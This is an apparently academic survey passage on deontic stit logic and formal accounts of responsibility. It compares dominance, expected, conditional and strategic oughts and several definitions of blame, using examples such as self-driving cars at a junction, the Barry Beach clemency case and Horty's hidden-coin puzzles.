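Reasoning by cases is only safe if the agent's choice doesn't affect which case it is in. Here is an argument for slacking that goes wrong for this reason:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Study** | 4 | 0 |
| **Slack** | 6 | 2 |

Studying makes passing more likely, so it can have a higher expected value than slacking, even though slacking is better by 2 whether the student passes or fails and so seems to dominate. If the chance of passing is 80% with study and 10% without, the expected value is 3.2 for studying and 2.4 for slacking.

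Horty's definition blocks this argument because it requires the cases to be other agents' choices, and stit models make simultaneous choices independent. Independence in stit means only that every combination of choices is possible, so one agent's choice can still carry information about another's. If both cars run the same software, they will probably either both slow down, which is worth 6, or both keep going, which is worth 0. Slowing down then looks clearly right, but keeping going is still undominated.

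Newcomb's problem is the best-known puzzle of this kind. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing €1,000. A being that predicts people's choices with 90% accuracy has put €1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Taking both boxes leaves you €1,000 better off whatever is in the closed one, but the expected winnings are €900,000 for taking one box and €101,000 for taking both. Philosophers still disagree about what to do, so a designer who adopts the dominance ought is siding with those who would take both boxes.

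### Expected value

A car usually has some idea of how likely other drivers are to yield. In *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace dominance with expected value, which takes such probabilities into account. The expected ought for p is true if every choice with the highest expected value guarantees p. When later choices matter, they calculate the value of a choice by assuming that the agent will choose as well as possible afterwards.

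Let q be the probability that B yields. Braking is worth 6, and keeping going is worth 10q + 0(1 − q), or 10q. If q is below 0.6, A ought to brake, and so ought to see to it that there is no crash. At 0.6 the choices tie, and A has no duty beyond what is already settled. Above 0.6 A ought to keep going, even though the chance of a crash may be almost 40%.

That alarming result comes from the numbers in the table, where a crash is only 6 points worse than braking. If we set the crash at −1,000, A ought to brake unless the probability that B yields is above about 99.6%. The expected ought can therefore capture how much certainty a risky action requires. The dominance ought can't, because it gives A no duty at either value of the crash. However, using the expected ought means treating B as part of the environment, a source of chance with no duties of its own.

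This logic can also handle the unreliable brakes that caused trouble for stit. The formulas inside the operator can mention probabilities, so A can have a duty to see to it that the probability of a crash is at most 0.001, even though it can't rule out a crash. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a drone carrying biohazardous material ought to see to it that its probability of avoiding a playground is at least 75%. Belnap and Perloff had recommended putting the probability into the result in this way.

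The definition fits a Markov decision process closely. Each visit to a state becomes a moment, each action becomes a choice, and the value of a history is its total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The choices with the highest expected value are then the actions an optimal policy would take. This assumes the probabilities are right. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) starts from the agent's beliefs instead.

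### Duties under a condition

Under the dominance ought, A has no duty to brake, but it does have conditional duties. To find out what A ought to do given X, we keep only the choices that allow at least one history where X is true. We then ignore the histories where X is false and compare what remains of each choice. According to Shea-Blymyer, ⊙([A cstit: p] / X) is true if every choice that is undominated in this comparison guarantees p.

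Given that B keeps going, braking is worth 6 and keeping going is worth 0, so A ought to brake. Given that B yields, braking is still worth 6 but keeping going is worth 10, so A ought to keep going. Both conditional duties hold at the same time.

We can't infer that A has an unconditional duty to brake just because B keeps going, since the unconditional ought compares all four histories, including those where B yields. If B had chosen to keep going a moment earlier, that choice would now be settled, and only histories where B keeps going would remain. The conditional and unconditional duties would then coincide. Factual detachment therefore works once the condition is settled. Many logicians had already adopted this compromise, and here it follows from the definition.

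The example of the cottage fence shows how this approach handles contrary-to-duty norms. Suppose having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8, and a fence of another colour 7. The owner ought to see to it that there is no fence and, given that there is a fence, ought to see to it that it is white. Both statements remain true while the owner is putting up a fence, and they do not lead to a contradiction.

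If the fence is permanent, every choice guarantees a fence, so the owner ought to see to it that there is one, and the prohibition on fences disappears. Shea-Blymyer objects that people can reason about norms that nobody can meet. *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (van Berkel, 2023) uses a deliberative ought, which also requires that the obligatory outcome could fail to happen. This removes the absurd duty to have a fence, but it doesn't restore the prohibition.

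### New duties after a violation

An agent may not need a conditional ought for the many violations that happen in stages. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider a car behind a slower one on a two-lane road. It can stay in its lane, or pull out to pass and risk a head-on collision. If it pulls out, it can then return to its lane or stay out and collide. Every history where it stays behind the slower car is better than every history where it pulls out, and if it does pull out, the histories where it returns are better than those where it stays out.

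At the first moment, the car ought not to pull out. If it pulls out anyway, it reaches a second moment, where only the worse histories remain, and there it ought to return to its lane. Both duties follow from one ranking of the histories, so nobody has to write a rule such as "if you have pulled out, go back".

At the second moment, however, the car no longer has a duty not to pull out, so its current duties do not show what it did wrong. A language with operators for the past can express it. In the logic of *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019), one can write that at some earlier moment the car ought to have seen to it that it stayed in its lane, but did not.

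The ranking needs more than two grades. Suppose a designer scores each complete history 1 for good and 0 for bad. For staying to strongly dominate pulling out, one of two things must be true:

- Every history where the car stays is worth 1. Then nothing that the car does after staying can be wrong.
- Every history where the car pulls out is worth 0. Then nothing that the car does after pulling out can make matters better or worse, so it has no duty to return.

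So the car can't have further duties that it could violate both after complying with an earlier duty and after failing to comply with it. Van Berkel proves a result of this kind for a story about two people, John and Paul, who ought to try to resolve their differences. If they succeed, each ought to thank the other, and if they don't, each ought to get help from friends. The story is consistent in van Berkel's logic, but no model that gives histories only two values satisfies it, while a model with values from 1 to 4 does.

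Yuko Murakami showed in 2005 that the logic without temporal operators can't distinguish two-valued utilities from real-valued ones, so the difference appears only when formulas can refer to the future. One could also avoid the problem by assigning new utilities to the histories at every moment. Horty thought a single assignment more natural, because a repaired violation then remains worse than compliance. Marking a machine's complete runs only as "pass" or "fail" therefore discards information that later duties depend on.

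### Duties over a whole course of action

Both the dominance ought and the expected ought concern what the agent's present choice guarantees. But a robot often reaches its goal only if it makes several good choices in a row. The 2024 paper by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrates this with an abstract model, which we can picture as a delivery robot's choice of route:

| First choice | Second choice | Possible values | Expected value |
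|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | None | 10 or 5, equally likely | 7.5 |
| Side street | Footpath | 7 | 7.0 |
| Side street | Alley | 8 (70%) or 4 (30%) | 6.8 |

The side street is worth 7.0, because the robot can then take the footpath. The main road is worth 7.5, so the robot ought to take it, and therefore ought to see to it that it doesn't use the footpath.

If the footpath is worth 10 instead of 7, the side street is also worth 10 and becomes the best first choice. But taking the side street doesn't guarantee that the robot will use the footpath, because it could still take the alley. So at the first moment the robot has no expected duty to see to it that it uses the footpath, even though the footpath is the only reason to take the side street.

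The strategic ought fills this gap. A policy is optimal if it picks only the best choices at every moment, and an agent strategically ought to see to it that p if p is true on every history possible under each optimal policy. The only optimal policy here is to take the side street and then the footpath, so the robot strategically ought to use the footpath.

The expected ought looks slightly inconsistent here. It values the side street at 10 by assuming that the robot will choose well later, but drops this assumption when determining what the side street guarantees. The strategic ought keeps the assumption throughout, which suits a trained agent that always follows its optimal policy but suits other agents less well. If the robot will turn into the alley, the side street is worth only 6.8, and the robot would do better to take the main road. Designers should be wary of deriving duties from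 a plan that the robot may not carry out because it still explores at random or its operators often override it.

### Duties that nobody wanted

Under all these definitions, an agent has a duty to bring about anything its optimal choices guarantee, however irrelevant. If A ought to brake, and braking always wears down the brake pads, then A ought to see to it that its brake pads wear down. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that staying in the lane in the overtaking example might also limit the motor's energy consumption. The car would then have a duty to limit it, even if nobody considered energy when assigning the values.

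They accept this, because limited consumption is a necessary condition of reaching a best history. The extra duties never require A to do anything except brake, but they make poor explanations. If someone asks what a car did wrong when it failed to brake, an answer about its brake pads is unhelpful. And if an engineer copies the derived duty into another car's specification, that car may wear down its pads for no reason.

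Van Berkel's deliberative ought removes duties to bring about what is already settled, such as the duty to start from the starting state. It doesn't help with the brake pads, since the wear was not already settled. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* acknowledges that a system may have thousands of duties, many of them trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore use feedback from the designer to learn which sorts of duty she finds interesting. This is a sensible way to search the list, but the logic doesn't distinguish relevant duties from irrelevant ones.

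### Dilemmas that disappear

An agent can never have both a duty to see to it that p and a duty to see to it that ¬p, because with finitely many choices at least one is optimal, and that choice can't guarantee both p and ¬p. If delivering the parcel and rescuing the person have equal value, the delivery robot has only the duty to deliver or rescue. If rescuing is better, no duty to deliver remains.

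The notes from Ruhr University Bochum contain a case where such an either-or duty is too weak. Rick and Morty are organising a party and should invite two guests. The result is worth 10 if they invite different guests, 2 if they invite the same one, 1 if only one of them invites anybody, and 0 if neither does. Each has two undominated choices, so each ought to invite the first guest or the second. As a pair, they ought to invite both guests. If Rick and Morty both invite the first guest, each has done his own duty, but the pair has failed in its duty.

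Shea-Blymyer doubts that default rules could restore the lost conflicts. Assigning more weight to one duty adds little, because the utilities already express a preference. A mechanism that releases the agent from an impossible duty makes it hard to tell whether the agent has violated a norm or had permission to ignore it. One could also adopt a logic in which contradictions don't imply everything, but that would mean giving up some widely accepted principles.

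The lack of conflicts is an advantage for planning. But the utilities don't represent what the robot still owes the customer, so something like Horty's account of conflicts or a remedy chain is needed for that.

### Duties without utilities

The duties derived so far are only as sound as the values assigned to the outcomes. Changing the value of a crash from 0 to −1,000 moved the threshold for braking from 60% to 99.6%, and the logic cannot determine which value is right. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that this is a reason to derive the duties, because a reward function already contains ethical judgements, and a designer who sees "the car ought to keep going" among the derived duties can tell that something is wrong with the numbers. This is a good argument for agents that already maximise a reward, but it is weaker for duties that come from a statute or a promise, where nobody has a number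 to start from.

Van Berkel and Lyon observe that moral problems are often hard to measure, and they define "ought" without utilities. At each moment, at least one of an agent's choices is ideal, and no choice contains both ideal and non-ideal histories. The agent ought to see to whatever every ideal choice guarantees. They also show how to turn their models into utilitarian ones without changing which formulas are valid.

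*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) describes a similar idea in legal terms. The model labels some of an agent's possible actions as allowed, and the agent ought to take one of them. For the two cars, a designer could label braking as allowed and continuing as not allowed. Car A then ought to brake whatever the odds, and nobody has to assign a value to a crash. The labels could come from an encoded traffic code, although somebody would still have to match each rule to the choices in the model.

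Labels also make it easier to describe duties that agents create for each other. Suppose someone has offered to buy Ann's phone. In Rong and Ding's logic, Ann has the power, by accepting, to create a duty for herself to hand over the phone and a duty for the buyer to pay. These duties begin one step later, because the logic assumes that no action can change what people ought to do at the moment it is taken. The logic can also express a borrower's duty to pay interest every year until the loan is repaid.

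Dropping the utilities doesn't solve the other problems. Braking still wears down the brake pads, so A still has a duty to see to it that they wear down. Conflicting duties are still impossible, because any allowed choice would have to guarantee both p and ¬p.

An agent can still have a duty only to bring about what one of its choices guarantees. A doctor who can't guarantee that a patient will survive has a duty to give the treatment, but not to save the patient. People will disagree about whether this is too lenient. Van Berkel distinguishes ten readings of the principle that "ought" implies "can". *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) criticises the utilitarian approach for building in certain properties of duty from the start, which makes the different readings cumbersome to accommodate.

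## Who is responsible when several agents could have acted otherwise

At the junction, car B has a duty to yield under the dominance ought, and car A has no duty. If both keep going and crash, only B has violated a duty. But A could have prevented the crash by braking, so a list of violated duties isn't enough to determine who was responsible. Logicians have therefore defined responsibility separately, based on the choices each agent had. The definitions below mostly leave aside what the agents knew or intended.

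### Two forms of responsibility

Naumov and Tao (2023), in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*, compare two definitions:

- *Responsibility for seeing to it*: the agent's own choice made the outcome unavoidable, and the agent had another choice that did not.
- *Counterfactual responsibility*: the outcome occurred, and the agent had a choice that would have prevented it whatever the other agents did.

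The dstit operator expresses responsibility for seeing to it that something is the case. Counterfactual responsibility comes from the principle, associated with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt thought the principle had many exceptions, but it is a common starting point.

When both cars keep going, neither alone sees to it that they crash, but each could have prevented the crash, so both are counterfactually responsible for it. If A brakes and B yields, each car sees to it that there is no crash, but neither is counterfactually responsible for the safe outcome, since neither could have forced a crash alone. An investigator therefore needs both definitions to identify the blame in the first case and the credit in the second.

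The two forms are closely related. Naumov and Tao prove that an agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome exactly when the outcome occurs and the agent refrains from preventing it. In the notation used for refraining, A is counterfactually responsible for p if and only if this formula is true:

p ∧ [A dstit: ¬[A dstit: ¬p]]

The reverse translation is impossible. Suppose a robot has three buttons. The red one always sets off an alarm, and the green one sometimes does. The blue one works like the red one in one model and like the green one in another. The robot presses blue and the alarm sounds. It saw to the alarm only in the model where blue works like red. It is counterfactually responsible in neither model, because it had no way to rule out the alarm. Naumov and Tao show that no formula about counterfactual responsibility can distinguish the two cases.

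### When the order of decisions matters

The two cars at the junction choose at the same time. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2024) instead studies agents who act in turn and can see what the others have already done. Its main example is a real case from Montana, where a court in 1984 sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years in prison for murder. By 2014, the state's Governor could grant clemency only if a Board first recommended it.

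| What happens | Result | Responsible for seeing to it | Counterfactually responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Board denies clemency | Prison | Board | Nobody |
| The Board recommends it and the Governor refuses | Prison | Governor | Governor |
| The Board recommends it and the Governor grants it | Freedom | Nobody | Board and Governor |

Beach goes free only if the Board and the Governor both agree, whichever decides first. But if the Governor went first, the two would swap places in the table. A Governor who refused would no longer be counterfactually responsible for keeping Beach in prison, because the Board could still have blocked his release. The same applies to a car in which a planner proposes an emergency swerve and a safety monitor can veto it. If the monitor vetoes the swerve, only the monitor is counterfactually responsible for the car not swerving. Reversing the order of the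 two modules also changes who is responsible.

Counterfactual responsibility extends easily to sequential decisions. An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome. Responsibility for seeing to an outcome is harder to extend. Shi requires that the agent could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept this ability throughout, and made the move that removed the last chance of a different outcome.

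Without the requirement about the last move, the Governor would be responsible for seeing to it that Beach stays in prison even when the Board denies clemency and the Governor never acts. The requirement about ability handles the case of a doctor who neglects a dying patient for six days and on the seventh gives a cure that is sure to work. The cure removes the last chance that the patient will die, but the doctor doesn't deserve credit for guaranteeing survival, because the patient could have died during the first six days.

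With these definitions, neither form of responsibility can express the other when agents act in turn, so an investigator needs both.

### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

Suppose cars A and B meet head-on in a narrow lane. Each swerves to the north side or the south side at the same moment, and they collide if they pick the same side. Both pick north. Neither car made the collision unavoidable by its own choice, and neither car had a choice that was certain to avoid it. This leaves a responsibility gap, because neither car is responsible in either sense, although the two together could have avoided the collision.

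Shi proves that no such gap can arise when only two agents act and they take turns. Unless the outcome was inevitable from the start, one agent, B, made the move that removed the last alternative. If B could guarantee the outcome all along, B is responsible for seeing to it. Otherwise, at some point B could not guarantee it. In a two-player game of this kind, whenever one player can't guarantee an outcome, the other can prevent it. So the other agent, A, could have prevented the outcome and is counterfactually responsible.

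The last step fails in the narrow lane, because neither car knows which side the other is choosing. If B chose after seeing A swerve, B would be responsible for the collision in both senses.

With three agents, gaps can arise even when everyone acts in turn. In December 2014, a bill in Montana's legislature proposed to let the Governor grant clemency without the Board's support. Suppose the Legislature rejects the bill and the Board then denies clemency:

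- The Legislature could not have freed Beach by approving the bill, because the Governor might have refused.
- The Board could not have freed him by recommending clemency, for the same reason. It also didn't see to it that he stayed in prison, because at the start the Legislature could still have taken away its veto.
- The Governor never had a chance to act.

Nobody is responsible for keeping Beach in prison, but the Legislature is counterfactually responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. If it had approved the bill, the Governor would have decided alone and been responsible for the result. The Board is also counterfactually responsible for this fact, because it could have passed the decision to the Governor. The state's House of Representatives did approve the bill in January 2015, and the Governor freed Beach that November.

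There can also be a gap in responsibility for a gap, and so on. Shi proves that these higher-order gaps eventually run out. Each level excludes at least one outcome that the previous level included, so in a game with n possible outcomes nothing is left after n − 1 levels. One or two levels have a natural use, since they can identify the manager who assigned the tasks badly or the designer of a machine that can't itself be held to account. But a complicated system can have thousands of possible outcomes, and knowing that somebody is responsible at the 900th level would be of little use.

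The opposite problem is that too many agents are responsible. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines diffusion as more than one agent being responsible for an outcome, such as the crash at the junction. Diffusion can lead to a bystander effect, where each agent leaves the problem to the others, or to a circle of blame. Giving one agent the whole decision removes both responsibility gaps and diffusion. Once Montana's bill had passed, for example, only the Governor could be responsible for what happened to Beach. But letting one agent decide everything also removes the protection that the Board's veto was meant to provide.

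### Too many sufficient causes

An outcome is overdetermined if several actions occurred and fewer would have been enough to cause it. Naumov and Tao take an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Who is responsible depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms, the case has the same structure as the crash at the junction, since both companies' waste is needed. If it takes 50, either company's waste would have been enough, so each sees to the death of the fish but neither could have prevented it alone.

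Lawyers have two tests for cases like this, and logicians have added both to stit. An action passes the *but-for test* if the outcome would not have occurred without it, given what everyone else did. An action passes the *NESS test* if it is a "necessary element of a sufficient set", meaning that it belongs to a set of actions that together guaranteed the outcome, and no smaller part of the set would have done so.

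| Case | Sees to it | Counterfactually responsible | Passes the but-for test | Passes the NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish die at 120 kg | Neither | Both | Both | Both |
| Fish die at 80 kg | A | A | A | A |
| Fish die at 50 kg | Both | Neither | Neither | Both |
| Cars swerve to the same side | Neither | Neither | Both | Both |

The but-for test differs from counterfactual responsibility because it holds the other agents' choices fixed. Car A had no option that was sure to avoid a collision in the narrow lane, so it was not counterfactually responsible. But given that B went north, A would have avoided the collision by going south, so the but-for test holds A responsible. The test fails in the fish example at 50 kilograms because, given what the other company did, neither company could have changed the outcome by acting differently. The NESS test handles both cases.

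Another weakness of the stit version of the but-for test is that it requires *every* alternative action to avoid the outcome. Suppose car A at the junction could also have accelerated, which would have led to the same crash. A's choice to keep going then fails the test, even though A could have braked. Adding a harmful option to the model can thus clear an agent of responsibility for an outcome it could have avoided.

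The but-for and NESS tests used in law don't distinguish an agent that does harm from one that fails to stop it. Suppose a robot pushes a crate down a ramp and the crate hits a worker, while a second robot that could have blocked the ramp stands still. Both robots pass both tests, because the injury required the push and the lack of a block. In standard stit, the first robot doesn't see to the injury, because the second could have prevented it.

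The extended logic distinguishes the robots by what each action would be expected to lead to if nothing interfered with it. Pushing the crate would be expected to injure the worker, but standing still would not, because there might be no crate to block. An agent is causally responsible if the outcome was an expected result of its action and the action passes one of the legal tests. By this definition, only the robot that pushed the crate is responsible. This matches what most people would say, but the modeller has to specify which actions interfere with which, and modellers may disagree.

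### When one cause gets there first

In pre-emption, unlike overdetermination, one potential cause takes effect before the other can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw is not a cause, since Billy's stone would have broken the bottle anyway. Under the NESS test, applied to the two throws as simultaneous actions that were each sufficient, Billy's throw is a cause as well as Suzy's.

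Naumov and Tao model the throws as one simultaneous round in which either stone might miss. Neither child's throw then guarantees the breakage, and neither child could have been sure of preventing it, so nobody is responsible. Suzy alone can be held responsible only in a model that represents the order of events.

Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, do this in the situation calculus, the language in which each situation is a history of actions. At each step, every agent makes one move, and all the moves take effect together. To find the causes of an outcome, they work backwards:

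1. Find the step at which the outcome became true and after which it stayed true.
2. Find the smallest sets of moves at that step that would have been enough, replacing all the other moves with "wait".
3. For each set, ask what made those moves possible and gave them their effect. Treat this as a new outcome and repeat.

In this version of the example, Suzy's stones are small, so she needs two throws to break the bottle, while Billy needs only one. If Suzy throws twice and Billy throws one step later, the bottle is already broken, so his throw is not part of any chain of causes.

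Now suppose Suzy has already thrown once and both children throw at the final step. One of the two complete chains contains Suzy picking up her stones and both her throws, and the other contains Billy picking up his stone and throwing it. No chain contains both final throws, because one was enough. Karimian and colleagues prove that if two chains differ only in their earliest step, neither contains all of the other's moves at that step plus extra ones. They also prove that later events don't change a causal chain as long as the outcome remains true.

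### Causing an outcome and failing to prevent it

A chain of causes includes people who could not have changed anything and leaves out people who stood by. Karimian and colleagues therefore combine causation with a form of responsibility based on strategies. A group is *passively responsible* for an outcome if it could have avoided the outcome by following a different plan while everyone else kept to theirs.

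In one example, two killers each add half of a lethal dose to a drink. A waiter serves it, and a guard who could have intervened does nothing. If the waiter hadn't served the drink, the second killer would have served it at the next step. The outcome is an attempted murder, which requires the full dose.

| Group | Causally responsible | Passively responsible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
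| The waiter | Yes | No | No |
| The guard | No | Yes | No |

Karimian and colleagues state as a theorem that neither kind of responsibility implies the other, as the waiter and the guard illustrate. If both kinds are required, only the killers among these three groups are responsible.

But the definition is too broad when applied to larger groups. The killers and the waiter all contributed to the same chain of causes, and together they could have avoided the outcome. So the three of them also have combined responsibility, although the waiter adds nothing to the group's ability to prevent the outcome. Karimian and colleagues acknowledge that passive responsibility passes from any group to every larger group that contains it, and they recommend focusing on the smallest responsible groups. In this example, each killer then qualifies individually, because leaving out half of the dose would have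 prevented the attempt.

They also leave open how to divide responsibility within a group, and they don't represent obligations. A customer who happened to see the poison and could have intervened would be passively responsible too, even if intervening wasn't their job. An obligation could explain why the guard seems more to blame than the customer.

### Responsibility before and after the event

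The definition of passive responsibility builds on earlier work in LTLf, which is linear temporal logic for runs that come to an end. A delivery or a recorded car journey is a run of this kind. The LTLf definitions, as Karimian and colleagues report them, concern one agent and treat everyone else as its environment. They distinguish responsibility that an agent can anticipate from responsibility that an observer attributes afterwards:

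- An agent *anticipates* passive responsibility under a plan if there is some behaviour of the environment with which the plan leads to the outcome and a different plan would avoid it.
- An observer *attributes* passive responsibility if the outcome has occurred and a different plan would have avoided it, given some behaviour of the environment that fits the recorded history.

An agent can also have *active* responsibility for an outcome, which means that its plan forces the outcome however the environment behaves, and that it had another plan that would have left a chance of avoiding the outcome. This resembles responsibility for seeing to it that the outcome occurs.

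A car can use anticipated responsibility to choose a plan. If car A plans to keep going at the junction, it could be responsible for a crash, because B might keep going too and braking would then have avoided the crash. If A plans to brake, it has no anticipated responsibility. In the narrow lane, A could be responsible whichever side it picks, so a planner that rejected every plan with anticipated responsibility would have none left. It would need some way to compare the risks.

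Anticipated responsibility doesn't always lead to blame. If A keeps going and B yields, there is no crash for A to be responsible for. Karimian and colleagues prove, for their group version, that if everyone follows the expected plans and the outcome occurs, the group that anticipated responsibility is responsible afterwards. Conversely, anyone who is responsible afterwards could have anticipated it.

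The words "some behaviour" in the second definition affect whether the waiter is responsible. In the history of the poisoned drink, the waiter serves it at the second step, so nobody sees what the second killer would have done at the third. That history also fits a killer with no back-up plan. With such a killer, the attempt would have failed if the waiter hadn't served the drink, so the waiter is passively responsible under the LTLf definition. Karimian and colleagues reach the opposite result because they specify the killer's back-up plan as part of the example, even though the killer never acts on it.

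### Degrees of responsibility

All these definitions give a yes or a no for each agent or group, which can hide large differences. Naumov and Tao describe a salsa team that can compete only if Alice and at least one of her three partners turn up. None of the four turns up. Alice sees to it that the team can't compete, since it needs her. Nobody could have prevented this outcome alone, so no individual is counterfactually responsible. The smallest groups that could have prevented it are the three pairs made up of Alice and one partner. Alice belongs to all three pairs and each partner belongs to only one, which suggests that she should bear more of the responsibility.

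Some accounts assign numerical degrees of responsibility. One, which Karimian and colleagues mention, bases an agent's degree on the number of changes required to avoid the outcome. For example, if a candidate needs six votes and gets seven, two voters would have to change their votes to alter the result.

*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes a different measure, called causal backward responsibility, for games in which agents act in turn. An agent can be responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome, alone or with others. When Suzy's stone hits the bottle just before Billy's, each gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2, whereas Billy gets 0 on the other measure. An even split makes sense if the question is who could have prevented the outcome, because both would have had to act differently to save the bottle. But it doesn't show whose stone broke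 the bottle, which is consistent with the measure corresponding exactly to the but-for test under one translation of causal models into games.

### Responsibility for risks

Probability causes a more serious problem. If A's brakes are even slightly unreliable and A never touches them, A is no longer counterfactually responsible for the crash that follows, because braking might not have worked.

Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, address this by treating a high risk as something for which agents can be responsible. An agent can then be to blame even if no harm occurs, as in the offence of leaving a gun where a child can reach it. They give two examples:

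| Agent | Risk beforehand | Options and the risk under each |
|---|---|---|
| Medical adviser choosing a treatment | 60% chance that the patient dies | A: 55%, B: 30%, C: 10% |
| Self-driving car on a motorway | 0.001% chance of an accident | Speed up: 0.005%, keep the same speed: 0.001%, stop in a car park: 0% |

No treatment is certain to save the patient, so under the usual definition the adviser is never responsible for the patient's death. Gladyshev and colleagues think the adviser should be responsible if it chooses A or B, because C is safer. They therefore propose that agents are responsible for not choosing the safest option. But for the car, this would make anything except stopping blameworthy. For such cases they offer a second definition, which holds agents responsible only if they increase the existing risk. The car may then keep its speed but not speed up.

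Neither definition suits both examples. Under the second, an adviser that chose treatment A would not be held responsible, since A lowered the risk from 60% to 55%, even though C would have lowered it to 10%. The cases seem to differ in whether the safer option has a drawback. Choosing C over A has none for the patient in the example, whereas a car that always stops in the car park never delivers its passengers. A designer who wants one rule for both would have to include such drawbacks in the model, which brings back the problem of choosing utilities.

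Gladyshev and colleagues also prove that their logic has a complete set of axioms and an efficient model-checking procedure. A program can therefore check these definitions once someone supplies the probabilities.

### What an observer needs to know

After a crash, an investigator usually has a log of what each machine did. None of the definitions can be applied to the log alone, because they all depend on what could have happened but didn't.

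| Definition | What the log must show | What else the observer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing to it, in one round | The agent's own choice | Everything that could have followed from this choice and from its alternatives |
| Counterfactual responsibility | The outcome and the points on the way to it | Whether the agent had a strategy at any of those points that was sure to prevent the outcome |
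| But-for test | Every agent's choice | What would have happened if this agent alone had acted differently |
| NESS test | Every agent's choice | Which sets of these choices were enough for the outcome |
| Chain of causes | Every move, in order | What each move requires and what it changes |
| Responsibility for risk | The agent's choice | The probability of harm under each of its options |

Missing or inaccurate data therefore affect the definitions differently. If B's log is lost, an investigator can still establish that A was counterfactually responsible for the crash at the junction, because braking would have prevented it whatever B did. In the narrow lane, the investigator needs to know which side B chose to apply the but-for test. An inaccurate clock could produce the wrong chain of causes, because reversing the recorded order of two throws changes which one appears to have broken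 the bottle.

Even with a perfect log, somebody has to model the alternatives. Shi shows that the time a program needs to find every outcome for which a given agent is responsible is proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the number of points in the game tree. The tree grows quickly with the number of choices. If two cars each choose among five manoeuvres ten times, there are more than 95 trillion possible courses of events. An investigator would have to simplify the model, and leaving out an option such as swerving onto the verge could remove an agent's responsibility.

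When agents act in turn, the but-for test also requires the observer to know how the others would have reacted. Shi points out that the observer often can't know this. If the Board denies clemency, for example, only the Governor can tell what he would have decided. Shi adds that blaming an agent for a plan it never carried out would amount to punishing thoughtcrime. But the waiter's case shows that such a plan can matter for someone else's responsibility, even if it is no reason to blame the agent who had it.

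It is easier to find out what a machine would have done than what a governor would have done. If B's software is available, an investigator can simulate the junction with A braking and run the software to see what B would have done. This requires the same version of the software, the same sensor data and any random numbers it used, so a useful log has to record these along with the car's movements.

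## How knowledge and intention change duty and blame

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* adapts a case from the 1982 film *The Verdict*, in which a patient needs urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is safe if the patient hasn't eaten for at least eight hours, and deadly otherwise. The patient had a full meal an hour before arriving, but because of a mistake in the chart, the anaesthetist doesn't know this and gives the drug, and the patient dies. The anaesthetist saw to the patient's death and could have prevented it by withholding the drug. The same is true of a poisoner, so definitions that mention only choices and outcomes don't distinguish between the two.

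### Knowingly seeing to something

Logicians represent knowledge in a stit model by adding a relation that links the moment/history pairs an agent can't distinguish. K<sub>A</sub> p ("A knows that p") is true at m/h if p is true at every pair linked to m/h. A knowingly sees to it that p if K<sub>A</sub>[A cstit: p] is true.

*Doing without action types* illustrates the difference with a face-down deck of cards. An agent told to pick a card can pick the queen of diamonds, because one of her choices is to take that card, so ◇[A cstit: queen] is true. But she doesn't know which card that is, so she can't pick it knowingly, and ◇K<sub>A</sub>[A cstit: queen] is false.

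Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, put two conditions on the relation:

- Agents know no more than their own choices guarantee: K<sub>A</sub> p → [A cstit: p].
- If an agent can't distinguish two moments, each option at one has a counterpart at the other that looks the same to the agent. It follows that ◇K<sub>A</sub> p → K<sub>A</sub>◇p.

Under the first condition, car A at the junction can't know that B is yielding at the same moment. The condition also makes knowing something equivalent to knowingly seeing to it, so a car that knows it is raining "knowingly sees to it" that it is raining. As with cstit, also requiring that the result could have failed removes this oddity.

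### Betting on a hidden coin

Horty devised three puzzles about what an agent ought to do when it lacks a relevant fact. In each one, agent B puts a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it from agent A. A can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. A correct bet wins €10 and a wrong one wins nothing. The puzzles differ only in what A gets for not betting, which is €5, €10 or nothing.

In the €5 version, the dominance ought requires whatever all of an agent's undominated choices guarantee. If the coin is heads up, betting on heads is best, so A ought to bet on heads and therefore ought to gamble. If it is tails up, A ought to bet on tails, so again it ought to gamble. Since A ought to gamble at both of the moments it can't distinguish, it *knows* that it ought to gamble. But it doesn't know which bet to place, and it could have had €5 for certain by not gambling.

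In the €10 version, not betting is as good as a correct bet and carries no risk, so A clearly ought not to gamble. The dominance ought doesn't imply this, because the correct bet is also undominated. In the version where not betting pays nothing, A knows it ought to win but can't knowingly win, so this knowledge doesn't help it choose.

The problem arises because B has already placed the coin when A bets. Under the definition, only the side that is actually up then matters, as though A could see it. If B placed the coin at the same moment as A bet, heads and tails would be two cases to compare, and not betting would dominate both bets in the €10 version.

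### Horty's repair

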